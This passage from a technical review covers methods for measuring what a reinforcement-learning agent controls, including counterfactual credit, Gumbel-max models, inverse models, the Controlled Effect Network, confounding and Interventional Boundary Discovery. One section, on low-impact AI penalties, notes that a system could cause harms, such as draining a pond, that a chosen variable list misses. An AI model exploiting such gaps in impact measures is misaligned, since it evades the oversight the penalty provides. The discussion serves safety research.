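CAI can identify the objects that a robot can't influence at a given moment. A later paper, *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues, 2024), uses this to make new training data by replacing the states of those objects with their states from other recordings. For example, if a robot always opens a microwave before it slides a cabinet open, a program that learns from the recordings may fail to open the cabinet when the microwave is closed. The replacement can produce a recording in which the cabinet slides open beside a closed microwave. The method assumes that the objects hardly ever affect each other.

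Over-attribution does little harm here. If CAI wrongly marks the microwave as controllable, the program loses one possible swap. The opposite mistake is worse, because it could produce a recording in which a kettle moves with no hand near it. A measure that credits every action whenever any action could matter tends to make the less harmful mistake.

Few studies have directly compared the methods' accuracy. When Chuck and colleagues tested JACI in 2024, they noted that researchers had previously judged the rival methods by how much they helped agents learn, rather than by whether they detected interactions correctly. Their own comparison covered gradients, attention weights and random replacement of an object's state, but not CAI.

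Hu, Stone and colleagues (2023), in *ELDEN*, do compare their method with CAI's estimate, and report that theirs is more accurate and cheaper to compute. They also start from the but-for test, but consider only alternatives close to what actually happened. An object's next state depends on an input *x*, such as the action or another object's state, if

|∂*p*(*s*′*ⱼ* | *s*, *a*) / ∂*x*| ≥ ε

A slight change in *x* must change the probability of the actual outcome at a rate of at least ε, a threshold the designer sets.

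With continuous actions, this changes the result for the robot arm that moves away from an object. CAI gives that state a high score because the arm could have reached for the object instead. A slightly different movement away would still have missed the object, so the derivative is zero and the arm gets no credit for leaving it alone.

Considering only nearby alternatives also excludes some real effects. If a robot pushes a door hard enough to latch it shut, pushing slightly harder or softer would have the same result, so the robot gets no credit for closing the door. If an agent stands still well inside a bomb's blast radius, moving a few centimetres wouldn't have saved it, so the measure doesn't attribute the lost health to standing still.

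## Chance events and later actions in the comparison

Unlike mutual information, a measure that compares single outcomes can credit the agent with the spider's random steps. Suppose that in the box state the agent stays and the spider steps up. A program then applies the but-for test by simulating the same state with the agent going left. If the simulated spider picks its step at random again, it steps in a different direction three times out of four.

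The agent has four alternatives to staying. If the program simulates each one separately, the probability that all four simulated spiders step up is (1/4)⁴ = 1/256. With probability 255/256, at least one steps elsewhere, and the agent gets credit for the spider. The agent also got unwanted credit for the box at rest, but it could have moved the box. It can't affect the spider at all, so its credit for the spider is due entirely to chance.

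Averaging over many simulations removes the error, as do the expected values in Wilkins and Stathis's definition. But an average describes what usually follows an action, and sometimes the question is about a single occasion.

### Giving both worlds the same luck

A structural causal model separates chance from everything else. It computes the next state as

*s*′ = *f*(*s*, *a*, *u*)

where *u* stands for all the random draws in that step and *f* is a rule with no randomness of its own. The draws don't depend on the action. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, use such a model to ask whether a patient who died in hospital would have lived under a different treatment. One first works out from what happened which draws must have occurred, or at least how likely each of them is. Then one replaces the action and runs *f*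 again with the same draws.

The spider's draw is one of four directions. The spider went up, so its draw was "up". It also goes up in every imagined world, because the rule for its step doesn't use the agent's action.

A programmer can get nearly the same result by saving the state of a game's random number generator along with the game. This can fail if all objects take their random numbers from one list. If going left triggers an extra draw, say for how far the box slides, the spider gets a different number than it otherwise would and may change direction. Giving each object its own generator prevents this.

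An agent can also allow for luck without a full model. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who joins a football game with strangers and plays badly, but wins because her teammate Megan is very good. If a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and Alice thought each equally likely, her expected result, or baseline, was 0. The win exceeds this by 1, so a standard algorithm makes her more likely to repeat all her mistakes. A baseline that accounts for Megan's skill is close to 1, so Alice's actions get almost no credit.

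Mesnard and colleagues prove that a baseline can use hindsight like this without biasing what the agent learns, as long as the information is independent of the agent's action in any given state. Megan's skill meets this condition. Her goal may not, because if Alice's pass led to it, including the goal in the baseline would take away credit that Alice deserves.

### A machine with two buttons

Sharing the draws requires deciding what the same draw would have produced after a different action, because the transition probabilities (how likely each next state is after each action) don't determine this.

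A machine has two buttons, A and B, and pressing either one shows heads half the time. The table gives two ways to build it. In both, the machine draws a hidden 0 or 1 before each press.

| Hidden draw | First machine, A | First machine, B | Second machine, A | Second machine, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | heads | heads | heads | tails |
| 1 | tails | tails | tails | heads |

If a player presses A and sees heads, pressing B would also have given heads on the first machine, but tails on the second. The choice of button therefore never matters on the first machine and always matters on the second. Players can't tell which machine they have, however often they play, because each press shows only one entry in the table and the next press comes with a new draw. On both machines, each button gives heads half the time, so the mutual information between the button and the result is zero. If a third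 machine made a separate draw for each button, the choice would matter half the time, and players couldn't distinguish that machine either.

We could settle the question by opening the machine or learning how it works in some other way. The same is true of the spider. If it turned a quarter circle to the right of its chosen direction whenever the agent went left, its probabilities would stay the same. The mutual information would be zero, even though the agent would change the spider's path every time it went left. We can say that the spider ignores the agent only because we know the spider's rule.

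This matters in court because, as Oberst and Sontag point out, proving fault in a malpractice case requires showing that the injury wouldn't have happened if the doctor had met the standard of care. Even a perfect trial of both treatments would show only how likely injury is under each one.

The probabilities do limit the possible answers. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derive bounds that cover every causal model compatible with them. Suppose an outcome has probability *p* after the actual action and *q* after the alternative, and it occurred. Without further assumptions, the probability that the alternative would have led to it too lies between

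max(0, (*p* + *q* − 1) / *p*) and min(1, *q* / *p*)

For the two buttons, *p* and *q* are both 0.5, so the bounds are 0 and 1 and rule nothing out. If both were 0.9, the bounds would be 0.89 and 1. The problem is therefore worst where chance plays a large part. In a simulated grid world where moves usually worked, the average gap between the bounds was 0.10, excluding transitions that the bounds ruled out entirely. When moves were much less reliable, the average gap was 0.65.

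### The Gumbel-max convention

If nobody knows the mechanism, one can still adopt a convention about it. Oberst and Sontag propose giving each possible outcome *j* its own random draw *gⱼ* from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The outcome that occurs is the one with the highest value of

log *pⱼ* + *gⱼ*

where *pⱼ* is the probability of outcome *j* after the chosen action. Each outcome then wins with exactly the right probability. A different action changes the probabilities but keeps the draws.

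Buttons A and B have the same probabilities, so under the convention the same outcome occurs whichever button is pressed. The convention therefore amounts to assuming the first machine. Now suppose that B gives heads 80 per cent of the time. A player who got heads with A would certainly have got heads with B, and one who got tails with A would have had a 60 per cent chance of heads with B.

They chose this convention because it satisfies a condition they call counterfactual stability. If outcome *i* occurred, a different action could have led to *j* instead only if it multiplies the probability of *j* by more than that of *i*. Other conventions can break this rule. For example, one action might lead to outcomes 1 to 4 with probabilities of 25, 25, 30 and 20 per cent, and an alternative with probabilities of 0, 25, 25 and 50 per cent. One convention is to lay each action's outcomes end to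 end along a line, each with a length equal to its probability, and pick a random point to use on both lines. If the point falls on outcome 2 for the first action, it falls on outcome 3 for the alternative. This is odd because the alternative makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 equally likely. Swapping outcomes 3 and 4 on the lines changes the answer to 4, the only replacement that stability allows.

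Stability is an intuition about what counterfactuals ought to be like, and Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can distinguish their mechanism from others with the same probabilities. Stability also allows some odd results. Lally and colleagues describe a process that moves from state 0 to state 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and is observed moving to state 1. From state 1, the process moves to state 0 or 2 with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. But if we ask what would have happened had it started in state 1 instead, the Gumbel-max convention gives a probability of 0.65 for moving to state 2. The process could have moved to state 2 in the real world and didn't, which is hardly a reason to think that move more likely in the imagined one. Lally and colleagues add a condition that rules out this increase and returns the probability to 0.6.

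For a measure of influence, their approach would give a range of credit instead of a single number. The range would often be wider in practice, because an agent usually has to estimate the transition probabilities too. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) derives bounds under the Gumbel-max convention when each probability is known only to within an interval.

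### When the observed path stops mattering

Under the Gumbel-max convention, each possible next state has its own random draw, so an observed step gives information only about the states it could have led to. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues prove in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) that if the imagined step could lead only to states that the observed step could not, the counterfactual probabilities are the same as they would be without the observation.

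This can happen in a single step. If we treat the whole grid as one state, staying leads to four possible next states, one for each step of the spider, all with the agent where it was. Going left leads to four others, all with the agent one cell further left. The two sets have no state in common, so we can't infer the spider's step in the imagined world from its observed step, and the two steps again differ three times out of four. To make the spider take the same random step in both worlds, we have to apply the convention to each object separately, so the fix depends on how the designer has divided the world into objects.

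Over many steps, the imagined path tends to drift away from the observed one even if the division is good. A patient who gets a different treatment may soon be in a condition that the real patient never came near, and the calculation is then a forecast for patients in general. Kazemi and colleagues therefore allow the imagined path to visit only states from which it can return, within *k* steps, to a point where the observation is still informative. In one test, an agent on a four-by-four grid fell into a dangerous square on the third step. No permitted path did better than the observed one unless *k* was at least 7, which allowed the agent to reach its goal. A small *k* keeps the answer tied to the actual accident but may rule out every path that avoids it.

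### Ten steps instead of one

Many effects take longer than one step to appear. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DECHRL*, note that earlier methods, including Corcoll and Vicente's, look for causes only one step back and so miss delayed effects. Their agent learns which variables affect which others and how long each effect takes, then accounts for these delays when it measures its empowerment. They report good results in grid games with delays of up to eight steps.

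A longer window also increases the number of alternatives. With five actions, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible sequences over ten steps. If any of them can serve as the alternative, everything the agent could reach counts as controllable. In one step on an open grid, the agent can push a box only if it is in one of the 4 neighbouring cells. In ten steps, it can push a box in any of the 220 cells within ten moves. The proof that the but-for test credits every action or none also applies to sequences, so an agent that stands still for ten steps gets credit for every box within range.

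One remedy is to limit how far the alternative can depart from what the agent did. Kazemi and colleagues build on a method by Tsirtsis and colleagues that changes at most *m* actions in the observed sequence. If *m* is 1, only 41 sequences remain, including the observed one.

### What the agent does afterwards

To judge a single action by its later effects, we must specify the actions that follow it in both worlds. Suppose the agent starts in the box state, and its policy is to push the box two cells left and then stop. Over four steps, it goes left twice and then stays twice. The table compares the first "left" with going up, under three rules for the remaining steps. The numbers are changes in the box's position.

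| Rule for the later steps | If the agent first goes left | If the agent first goes up | Credit for the first "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| null actions | stay, stay, stay: −1 | stay, stay, stay: 0 | −1 |
| same policy | left, stay, stay: −2 | down, left, left: −2 | 0 |
| same later actions | left, stay, stay: −2 | left, stay, stay: 0 | −2 |

If the comparison assumes null actions after the current step, each push gets credit for moving the box one cell. If the alternative to the current action is also the null action, the credits for successive steps add up to the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the agent had done nothing throughout. Some penalties for side effects use this rule to include delayed effects. But the rule gives no credit for preparation, such as walking across a room to reach a box. The walk moves nothing if the agent then stops, so the final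 push gets all the credit.

The advantage function assumes that the agent keeps following the same policy afterwards. This is useful for judging whether a choice left the agent worse off, since a detour that the agent would have made up for does little harm. But it can fail completely as a measure of who moved the box. Given enough time, the agent would have made up for missing either push, so neither push gets any credit, even though the box is two cells from where it started. The agent's later behaviour acts as a backup, like the second robot arm that could have pushed the box alone.

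Repeating the same later actions gives the first "left" credit for both pushes, because if the agent goes up instead, the second "left" moves it along the row above the box. Kazemi and colleagues object that imposing the observed actions may make no sense once the paths diverge. A driver who misses a junction and then makes every later turn as planned will soon be far off the route, and the measure would attribute all of that to the missed junction.

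### Small differences that grow

In some systems, even a fixed rule for later behaviour gives the agent credit for almost everything. If every difference doubles at each step, one that starts at a millionth of full size reaches full size in about twenty steps, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. A difference a thousand times smaller takes only ten more. An agent that pushes a box also moves the air around it, so under the but-for test it would eventually get credit for the weather. Using the same random draws in both scenarios doesn't help, because the action itself creates the difference.

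Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025), in *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*, tested how well one can calculate such counterfactuals. They simulated the Lorenz system, three equations derived from a simplified model of moving air. They estimated the random disturbances from noisy observations, changed one starting value by 0.0001, and recalculated the path with the same disturbances. With the true parameters, the recalculated path followed a reference path for about 500 steps before diverging. It diverged after about 300 steps with parameters estimated from the data, and after about 10 with parameters drawn from the range that fitted the data.

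The reconstruction of what actually happened remained accurate throughout, so a model that fits the observed events well may still give badly wrong counterfactuals. A model in which growth levels off gave much more reliable results. However, the calculated paths included random disturbances and the reference path did not, so they would have diverged somewhat even with perfect estimates.

### Comparing coarse descriptions

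Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, face this problem because they want to penalise an AI system for changing the world more than slightly, compared with a world in which the system never came on. Everything the system does or doesn't do has some physical effect. In their example, the system makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because there are apricots instead of biscuits, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast passes the but-for test, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count it as a high impact, since many other small things could have swung such an election.

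They propose describing the world by a long list of chosen variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same values count as the same, wherever their atoms are. The penalty then compares how probable each combination of values *v* is with the system on and off:

*R* = max*ᵥ* | P(*v* | on) − P(*v* | off) |

If nobody could have predicted the effect of the apricots, serving them doesn't change the probability that Alice will win, so it adds nothing to the penalty. Comparing probabilities leaves out unpredictable effects, whereas sharing the draws, the fix for the spider, would show that the breakfast decided the election. The result depends on who is predicting. If the system could foresee how apricots would affect this voter, the probabilities would differ and the breakfast would count, which seems right.

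The formula can miss large changes, though. Suppose the list has 100 yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to be yes or no with the system off, and the system makes each one 90 per cent likely to be yes. No combination of values then has a probability above 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so *R* is smaller than that even though the system has affected every variable. Adding up the differences over all combinations would detect this case, and Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula only as one option.

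A more basic objection is that someone has to choose the variables. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that this needs care. For example, the system's own electricity consumption can't be included, because it would reveal whether the system was on, but a whole country's consumption could be. They suggest using millions or even billions of varied characteristics, so that no system could gain great power without disturbing some of them. This may work against a system that tries to take over the world, but it does less to prevent smaller harms. A system could drain a village pond without noticeably affecting the air pressure in Dhaka or the Shanghai stock exchange, and the penalty would cover the pond only if someone had included it as a variable.

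## Learning influence from data

Unless the environment is a game that a program can save and restore, a model has to predict the outcomes of the actions the agent didn't take. The model is usually a neural network trained on recorded experience, and its errors lead to errors in the measured influence. Suppose that in the box state the spider has a 25 per cent chance of stepping up whether the agent goes left or stays, but the network predicts 26 per cent if the agent goes left and 25 per cent if it stays. A measure that counts any difference between predicted outcomes as influence will credit the agent with the spider. It will probably credit the agent with the walls too, since a network hardly ever gives exactly the same prediction for two different actions.

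A threshold removes errors this small, but it doesn't help with errors caused by how the agent behaved while collecting data. Those errors can be large and may not shrink with more data.

### Predicting the action

One popular method avoids predicting outcomes altogether. An inverse model takes two successive observations and predicts which action the agent took between them. In the version that Mohamed (2021), in *Motivating Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control their Environment*, describes, a network *f* compresses each observation *o* into a short list of numbers, called features. A second network then estimates the probability of each action from the features before and after it:

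*p*(*a* | *f*(*o*), *f*(*o*′))

The two networks train together. Because the list is short, *f* should keep what depends on the action and drop the rest. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) lists moving clouds and flickering backgrounds among the things such training filters out. *CF-JEPA* (2026) still uses the idea, applying it to a world model (a network that predicts what an agent will observe next) to divide the features into controllable and uncontrollable parts.

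But the features only have to identify the action. In the box state, the five actions leave the agent in five different cells, so the agent's movement is enough to predict the action perfectly, and *f* can drop the box without losing accuracy. The box would matter only if two actions moved the agent in the same way but affected the box differently. An inverse model can therefore make the opposite mistake to the but-for test and leave out a box that the agent has just pushed.

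It can also credit the agent with too much control. If the data come from an agent that moves right only when a bomb is about to explode, *f* can identify the action from the explosion, so the explosion counts as something the agent controls.

Features can be inadequate even when they predict every action correctly. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) gives the example of six states in a ring, where one action moves the agent forwards and the other moves it backwards. Suppose *f* gives opposite states the same features, so that states 1 and 4 look alike, as do 2 and 5, and 3 and 6. The agent always moves forwards to get from the first pair to the second, and backwards to return. The same holds for the other pairs, so the model makes no errors, although it can't distinguish opposite states. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors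 via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) proves that such failures can occur even in an environment without randomness.

The usual remedy is to predict the action from observations several steps apart. The proofs that this recovers everything the agent controls assume a finite number of states. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) points out that this assumption doesn't hold in its setting, where states and actions are continuous. It also notes that the method can fail for any fixed number of steps if the environment moves in cycles. The paper still uses a one-step inverse model, and treats the theory as motivation rather than a guarantee.

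### The Controlled Effect Network

Corcoll and colleagues designed the Controlled Effect Network (CEN) to detect the pushed box as well as the agent. It predicts the change in the image, *e* = *o*′ − *o*, as the sum of two parts. An encoder first compresses the observation. The normal branch receives only the compressed observation, while the controlled branch also receives the action. A decoder turns the output of each branch into an image of changes, *n*(*o*) for the normal branch and *c*(*o*, *a*) for the controlled one. Training minimises

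[*c*(*o*, *a*) + *n*(*o*) − *e*]² + α [*n*(*o*) − *e*]²

averaged over the pixels and the recorded steps. The first term penalises errors in the sum. The second penalises the normal branch for whatever it fails to predict alone, and α, which they set to 0.01, is the weight of that penalty. Without the second term the split would be arbitrary, because the controlled branch has enough information to predict everything, including the explosion.

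To see what the normal branch learns, take one observation and one pixel. Let *e*(*b*) be the change in that pixel after action *b*, and π(*b*) the probability that the data policy chose *b*. The normal branch doesn't know the action, so it must output a single number *n*. Its expected error is

Σ*ᵦ* π(*b*) [*n* − *e*(*b*)]²

The derivative of this with respect to *n* is 2[*n* − Σ*ᵦ* π(*b*) *e*(*b*)], since the probabilities add up to 1. The error is therefore smallest when *n* equals Σ*ᵦ* π(*b*) *e*(*b*), the average change under the data policy. The first term doesn't pull *n* away from this value, because the controlled branch can make that term zero for any *n* by outputting *e*(*a*) − *n*. A perfectly trained network would therefore give

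*c*(*o*, *a*) = *e*(*a*) − Σ*ᵦ* π(*b*) *e*(*b*)

This is the average baseline, so it depends on the agent's habits. If chance also affects the outcomes, the same argument works with *e*(*b*) replaced by the average change after each action.

The normal branch learns the average change because training minimizes squared error. If training minimized absolute error, the branch would learn the median change. For the box, the median is no movement, so an agent that stood still would get no credit.

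### Testing the masks

Corcoll and colleagues turn CEN's output into a mask of what the agent controlled by marking each pixel where the controlled branch predicts a change of more than 0.01 in either direction. (The printed formula has one inequality reversed, and would mark every pixel with no predicted change.) They compare these masks with those of the Attentive Dynamics Model (ADM), an inverse model that predicts the action from separate image patches and learns which patches to rely on.

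In one test, they hide all the changes outside the mask and train a small classifier on what remains to predict, for example, whether a box's horizontal position increased, decreased or stayed the same. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals from three training runs. The figures are the same in the preprint and the July 2022 journal version, and the last column comes from the journal version's appendix.

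| Environment and object | CEN | ADM | No mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Spiders*: agent | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.47 ± 0.23 | 1.00 |
| *Spiders*: spider (lower is better) | 0.35 ± 0.03 | 0.25 ± 0.03 | 1.00 |
| *Clusters*: agent | 0.76 ± 0.41 | 0.28 ± 0.08 | 1.00 |
| *Clusters*: boxes | 0.78 ± 0.37 | 0.32 ± 0.19 | 1.00 |
| *Lights*: distant lights | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 0.41 ± 0.14 | 1.00 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge*: agent | 0.66 ± 0.08 | 0.42 ± 0.23 | 0.97 |

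CEN does better than ADM on everything the agent controls. The result is most impressive for the distant lights, which the agent switches on with buttons elsewhere in the grid, because the lights are far from the agent and the three runs agree closely. The intervals overlap for the boxes in *Clusters*, a grid world in which the agent pushes coloured boxes onto matching blocks. A spread as wide as 0.37 could come from two good runs and one very bad one.

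ADM still predicted the action correctly about 88 per cent of the time, despite its poor masks. This supports the argument that a model can identify the action while ignoring much of what the agent did. The masks may also be poor because ADM marks whole patches and learns to select only a few of them.

The last column shows that the test is easy to pass. A mask that hides nothing scores 1.00 on the boxes and the lights, better than CEN, because nothing in those two environments moves unless the agent moves it. Only the spider and a skull in *Montezuma's Revenge* test whether a mask leaves out what the agent doesn't control. CEN hides most of the spider's movement, so it isn't just marking everything as controlled.

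The test also cannot detect the over-attribution that the average baseline causes. When an agent stands beside a box without pushing it, a perfectly trained CEN would credit the agent with a fifth of the change that a push would make, with the opposite sign. For any box that stands out from the floor, the size of this effect is far above a threshold of 0.01, so the mask would include the resting box. But the box's pixels didn't change, so including them in the mask doesn't affect the score.

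Corcoll and colleagues also compared CEN's masks with correct ones pixel by pixel. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, CEN's F1 score fell as it gradually began to mark a few pixels in frames where the agent controlled nothing. They attribute the fall to the F1 measure, which drops from 1 to 0 if a single pixel is wrong in such a frame. But they computed the correct masks by comparing each outcome with the *most common* one, whereas CEN learns the average. If most actions leave the agent where it is, standing still matches the most common outcome but differs slightly from the average. Some of the pixels counted as wrong may therefore be correct under the average baseline.

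The experiments with α support the same conclusion. In theory, any α above zero gives the same result, because the best *n* is the same. In practice, raising α towards 20 made the masks worse, specifically in frames where the agent controlled nothing. A low α probably keeps the normal branch from reaching the true average, so CEN may work well partly because it doesn't fully learn its baseline.

A further test used the networks' internal features instead of masks. For the movement of the boxes, CEN's controlled branch scored 0.95 and an ordinary inverse model scored 0.77. But a CEN with random, untrained weights scored 0.84, presumably because that branch receives the action as an input. For the distant lights, the inverse model scored 0.99 and CEN scored 1.00. The inverse model didn't need the lights to identify the action, so although an inverse model can discard information it doesn't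 need, it doesn't always do so.

The journal version lists four limitations. One is the gap between pixels and objects. Another is that the average may describe a world that could never occur, such as one where the box moves a fifth of a cell, so Corcoll and colleagues suggest learning the most common outcome instead. CEN also needs varied data for every action, ideally from a random policy, and it covers only effects that appear within one step.

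### Confounding by the data policy

For these tests, CEN learned from 500,000 steps of random play. In most records of behaviour, the actions aren't random, because people and trained agents choose them for reasons. If one of those reasons also affects the outcome and is missing from the records, even a perfect fit to the data gives the wrong answer.

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write the difference as two averages over a hidden factor *u*. For a result *r* in state *s*, what the records show is

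E[*r* | *s*, *a*] = Σ*ᵤ* E[*r* | *s*, *a*, *u*] P(*u* | *s*, *a*)

whereas someone who sets the action from outside would find

E[*r* | *s*, *do*(*a*)] = Σ*ᵤ* E[*r* | *s*, *a*, *u*] P(*u* | *s*)

The only change is in the last factor. In the records, the action carries information about *u*, and under an intervention it doesn't.

Their example is a doctor who prescribes an aggressive treatment on sensing that a patient is severely ill. To put numbers on it, suppose half of the patients are severely ill, and doctors treat 80 per cent of these and 20 per cent of the others. The treatment helps both groups:

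| Patients | Survive if treated | Survive if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| severely ill | 50% | 30% |
| mildly ill | 90% | 80% |
| as the records show | 58% | 70% |
| if doctors treated everyone or no one | 70% | 55% |

Most of the treated patients are severely ill, so 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 = 58 per cent of them survive. A network given data on treatment but not severity would learn that treating a patient lowers the chance of survival by 12 points, when treatment actually raises it by 15. More records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

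Hidden causes can also credit an agent with something it never touches. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, construct a case in which a hidden factor *C* influences both the agent's action and a distractor, meaning a part of the observation that the agent can't affect:

action = *C* + noise, distractor = *C* + noise, next state = β × action + noise

If *C* has variance 1, the first two noises have variance 0.1, the third has variance 2, and β is 1, the action shares 1.26 bits of information with the distractor and only 0.32 bits with the next state. By this measure, the agent seems to have about four times as much influence over the distractor as over its own state. Choosing actions at random removes the link with *C*, which is why Seitzer and colleagues defined CAI for random actions.

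### Interventional Boundary Discovery

Liu, Cheng and Bogdan base their procedure, Interventional Boundary Discovery (IBD), on random actions. At each step, an agent receives a list of numbers, such as the angles of its joints, mixed with distractors. IBD must identify which numbers the agent's actions can affect. A number counts as affected if setting some part of the action to some value would change that number's probability distribution at at least one later step.

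IBD runs the environment 80 times for 200 steps with a simple probe policy, whose actions rise and fall in waves and respond weakly to the state. It then does another 80 runs with random actions. For each number, it calculates the average size of the change over 1, 5 and 10 steps in each run, with the longer intervals included to detect delayed effects. If actions can't affect the number, these averages should be about the same in both sets of runs. A hidden cause of the actions makes no difference, because IBD doesn't test whether the number and the action move together.

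A Welch *t*-test compares two means without assuming equal variances. It gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect. IBD takes the smallest of the three probabilities for each number and multiplies it by 3 to allow for the three attempts. With 50 distractors, accepting everything below 0.05 would still admit two or three by chance, so IBD applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the *d* results from smallest to largest, finds the last position *k* at which the result is at most 0.05 × *k*/*d*, and keeps the first *k* numbers. This is meant to limit false discoveries to about 5 per cent of the numbers kept. The whole procedure takes two or three minutes on one processor core.

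Like the contingent regions of Bellemare and colleagues, IBD identifies what an agent can control, not what it did control. It is also coarser, because it gives one answer for the whole environment instead of one for each state.

### Results with distractors

In the main tests, some distractors drift independently, some imitate the scale and rhythm of real joint measurements, and some track the time elapsed in the run. The last kind can seem related to the agent's actions because the agent's behaviour also changes during a run. After IBD chooses which numbers to keep, a standard algorithm learns the task from those numbers alone.

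The largest gap was in *reacher_hard*, where a simulated arm must reach a target. Liu and colleagues added 50 distractors to its 6 real measurements. Gradient attribution trains a model to predict the next observation and selects the numbers whose predictions respond most to small changes in the action. Multistep inverse dynamics predicts the action from observations three steps apart and selects the numbers it relies on most.

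| Selection method | Total reward in *reacher_hard* |
|---|---|
| IBD | 929 ± 76 |
| the correct 6 measurements | 925 ± 75 |
| multistep inverse dynamics | 28 |
| no selection | 12 ± 7 |
| gradient attribution | 5 ± 10 |

The rewards make the differences in selection look larger than they are. The inverse model had to choose exactly six numbers, and it chose four of the six real measurements and two distractors. Its low reward was probably due mostly to the two measurements it left out, because an agent with all six measurements and six simple distractors earned 748. Liu and colleagues instead attribute the low reward to the two distractors it chose.

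This test also provides little evidence about hidden causes, because nothing in it drives both the actions and the distractors. Liu and colleagues tested these separately, with 12 distractors driven by a hidden process that could also disturb the actions. The next table gives the F1 scores for selecting the right numbers, averaged over three tasks.

| Selection method | Hidden process inactive | Hidden process drives both |
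|---|---|---|
| IBD | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| multistep inverse dynamics | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| mutual information with the action | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| gradient attribution | 0.56 | 0.46 |

This is much better evidence for randomising. Mutual information worked almost as well as IBD when the hidden process was inactive or affected only the distractors. Its score fell to 0.72 when the process affected only the actions, and to 0.40 when it affected both, with an average of 8.5 of the 12 distractors wrongly included. Gradient attribution scored poorly even without a hidden cause, so confounding can't explain most of its failure in *reacher_hard*.

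Liu and colleagues report that agents using IBD matched those given the correct measurements in 11 of 12 settings. One of the 11 is a hopping task in which neither agent learned anything useful, and both averaged a reward of 6. IBD also missed a quarter of the real measurements in that task.

### Where the test fails

IBD tests only how much a number changes from step to step, so it misses an action that shifts the number's level without affecting those changes. When Liu and colleagues added six numbers of this kind to each of three tasks, IBD found none of them in *reacher_hard* and very few in the other two. When they also tested the average level, they found all six every time, with few extra false discoveries. They recommend using both tests when nobody knows how the numbers arise.

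In the experiments with the hidden process, the rate of false discoveries was 8.7 per cent instead of the intended 5. The standard guarantee for the correction doesn't cover every kind of dependence between the tests, and these distractors imitate the real measurements. A stricter correction removed all the false discoveries but missed about 2 percentage points more of the real measurements.

The method also depends on the contrast between its two policies. If the probe policy chose uniformly random actions, the two sets of runs would be alike and IBD would detect no effects. Both policies may also fail to get far enough to reveal an effect. A robot that moves at random for 200 steps may never touch the object on the other side of the table, and IBD would then classify that object as something the robot can't affect.

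As a filter, it has a different weakness, because it removes everything the agent can't influence, including things that matter. The distractors in these tests were irrelevant by design. But in *Spiders*, the agent dies if it collides with the spider, and a filter that correctly classified the spider as uncontrollable would hide it from the agent.

### What randomising cannot repair

Random actions reveal an average effect for each situation the agent can distinguish. Suppose half of all boxes are bolted to the floor and the bolts don't show. Going left then moves a box in half of the trials, and a network trained on those trials would predict half the usual movement for every box. It would therefore credit the agent with moving even the bolted boxes. Better randomisation doesn't help, because the network lacks information about the box, not about why the agent went left.

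Someone must also decide what counts as one thing, because IBD starts from a list of separate measurements and a camera doesn't provide one. In *Spiders*, the agent can walk across most of the grid, so its actions affect most of the pixels, and a test on single pixels would keep all of these, including those that the spider crosses. Liu and colleagues suggest applying IBD to features from a trained network, but if one feature mixes the agent with the spider, the test can only keep both or discard both.

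Latent action models learn from video without a record of the actions, by inferring a code for what changed between two frames. *Segment to Focus* (2026) cites a result that simple versions of these models encode whatever varies most in the video, whether or not an agent caused it. To fix this, it outlines the relevant objects first and concentrates the training on them. Outlines from a ready-made segmentation program worked about as well as perfect ones, but the outlines already provide much of what the model was supposed to discover. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) instead adds true action labels for some of the data, which also helps considerably.

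Many actions are too dangerous or expensive to choose at random. IBD's 32,000 steps are easy to gather in a simulator, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a physical robot would need safeguards while doing so. A hospital can't prescribe aggressive treatment at random to find out what its doctors control, except in a carefully limited trial.

The alternative is to correct the records. If they include the severity of each illness, an analyst can calculate survival separately for severe and mild cases and weight the results by how common each is among all patients. In the example above, this gives the right answer of 70 per cent with treatment and 55 without. da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe the general version of this adjustment, which works only if the records contain enough of the factors that influenced both the choice and the outcome. The analyst can't confirm this from the records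 alone and has to know something about how the doctors made their decisions.

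## Paying an agent for its influence

Corcoll and colleagues rejected the but-for test partly because an agent rewarded for passing it would collect a reward for almost every action in every state. The harm from such a reward depends on whether the task can end and whether the measure covers the whole state or a single object.

### A reward for almost everything

A reinforcement-learning agent usually discounts later rewards, so that a reward *t* steps ahead counts for γ*ᵗ* of its value, with γ slightly below 1. Suppose the agent gets the same bonus *c* at every step of a task that never ends. The bonus then adds

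*c* + γ*c* + γ²*c* + … = *c* / (1 − γ)

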